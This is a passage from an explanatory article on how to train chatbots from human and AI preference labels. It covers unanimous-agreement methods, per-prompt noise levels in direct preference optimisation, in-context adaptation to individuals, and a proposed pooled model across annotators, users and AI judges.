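Unanimous verdicts for B are therefore about 3,000 times as common as those for A, which correctly shows that B has the higher average utility. But all ten people agree on B only about once in 10,000 attempts, so the method discards nearly all of the labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any method of this kind that trains the chatbot directly and reliably finds the average must discard labels in this way.

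They tested the unanimous method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset with new labels from three simulated groups, which preferred long, short and medium texts. The reward model's agreement with the average preference rose from 89.6% to 93.9%, and that of a chatbot trained directly on the labels rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The simulation redrew the three groups' labels until they agreed, which would be expensive with human annotators. It is more practical to train a separate reward model for each group and average their scores, but the developer still has to know the groups and assume that the scores are comparable across groups.

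### A noise level for each prompt

Some prompts produce noisier labels than others, perhaps because the request is unclear. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, give each prompt its own noise level, q:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)) / q))

Here q is the inverse of the travel researcher's scale, so choices alone can't separate it from the reward gap.

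Khorasani and colleagues therefore also use annotators' ratings of how much better one response is than the other. Even these ratings can identify q only under strict conditions, which a prompt with a single pair of responses can't meet. Because most prompts in their data have only one pair, they train a small network to predict q from the prompt's content and subject. They don't claim that its predictions equal the true noise.

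They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways. The table compares ordinary direct preference optimisation with two versions that also use strength ratings and adjust for length.

| Training method | Wins against ordinary method, 800 prompts | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary direct preference optimisation | 50.0% | 16.4% |
| Strength ratings, same q for every prompt | 56.6% | 17.8% |
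| Strength ratings, q predicted for each prompt | 65.3% | 21.6% |

Predicting q improved both results. But AI systems did the judging, and each main result comes from a single training run. The network may also have learned something other than noise, such as which tasks are difficult. Separate noise levels also don't solve the 70/30 problem, because dividing A's lead by q changes its size but still leaves A ahead.

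### Adapting to a new person

A developer can avoid averaging people's preferences by predicting what each person wants. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) give a language model a few of someone's choices as examples and ask it to predict the next one, without retraining it.

They tested this on 42 people who had chosen between pairs of foods. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the choices of most participants, then used it to predict the choices of a small group left out of training.

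| Example choices | Accuracy without response times | Accuracy with response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Response times helped most when the model had more examples. Sun and colleagues also present a proof that choices alone aren't enough to adapt to everyone, even with unlimited examples. The proof covers only a very simple one-layer model, which can't reverse the curve that connects preferences to choices. If one person's choices follow the logit formula, enough varied comparisons will reveal that person's preferences up to the usual scale, so the proof doesn't show that the information is missing from the choices.

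Food choices are also much easier to model than text. Participants had already rated every item, and Sun and colleagues used these ratings to describe the options. Nobody has a similarly short list of numbers that describes an AI answer. PRISM's six conversations per person were also far too few to measure individual preferences for length. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be better than personalisation when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

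### A pooled model for annotators, users and AI judges

Developers combine labels from different sources as well as from different people. The researchers who studied State Route 91 pooled real trips with survey answers in one model that let the two sources differ. A developer could do the same with labels from paid annotators, chatbot users and AI judges. This is a proposal, but researchers have tried parts of it separately, including noise levels for prompts, reliabilities for annotators and order effects for AI judges.

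For source s, the probability of preferring A to B could be

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(μₛ × (r(A) − r(B)) + oₛ × order + fₛ × familiarity)))

The rewards r(A) and r(B) are the same for all sources. Each source has its own scale, μₛ, which the developer sets to 1 for annotators as a benchmark. Order is 1 if A comes first and −1 if B does. Familiarity is 1 if A comes from the model that the user already talks to, −1 if B does, and 0 otherwise. It plays the same role as the bonus for the current trip in some travel models. After estimating the order and familiarity effects, the developer can train the chatbot on r alone.

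The separate scales prevent noise from distorting the rewards. In an invented example, the better answer's reward is 1 unit higher in both advice and coding. Users label the advice with a scale of 0.3, and AI judges label the code with a scale of 2. A model that ignores the scales estimates these differences as 0.3 for advice and 2 for coding. If both answers start equally likely and the drift penalty λ is 0.5, training makes the better answer 1.8 times as likely as the worse one for advice, but 55 times as likely for coding. With the correct scales, both ratios would be 7.4.

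The developer can estimate the scales only if different sources label some of the same pairs. If users see only advice and AI judges see only code, a slight preference for one advice answer over another could come from noisy users or from answers that are similar in quality. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings need a different formula, such as one that compares r(A) with a threshold for each user.

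Rescaling cannot reconcile data sources that imply different trade-offs. Suppose annotators value a step up in accuracy at 1 unit and a step up in flattery at 0.2, while users' choices imply values of 0.3 for accuracy and 0.6 for flattery.

| How A differs from B | Annotators who choose A | Users, if they were only noisier | Users, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step more accurate | 73% | 57% | 57% |
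| One step more flattering | 55% | 51% | 65% |

A scale of 0.3 fits how users react to accuracy but not how they react to flattery. For the same reason, noise could not explain the gap on State Route 91. A developer should therefore give each source its own weights for measured attributes such as accuracy, flattery and length, and check whether this fits the labels better. If it does, the sources make different trade-offs, and someone has to decide which source's to use, because fitting the model can't determine that.

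A high scale shows that an AI judge is consistent, but the judge may still be wrong. Because consistent labels carry more information about close pairs, a large number of AI labels could pull the shared rewards towards the judge's own trade-offs.

The pooled formula also doesn't account for disagreement within a source. If the users split into a 70% majority and a 30% minority, A will still score higher. The State Route 91 model handled such differences with a personal term for each driver, and a developer could add one for each annotator or user who has supplied several labels. But these terms may not vary as much among AI judges as among people. A thousand labels from one AI model reflect only one judge's preferences, so the developer should use only human labels to estimate how much people differ.
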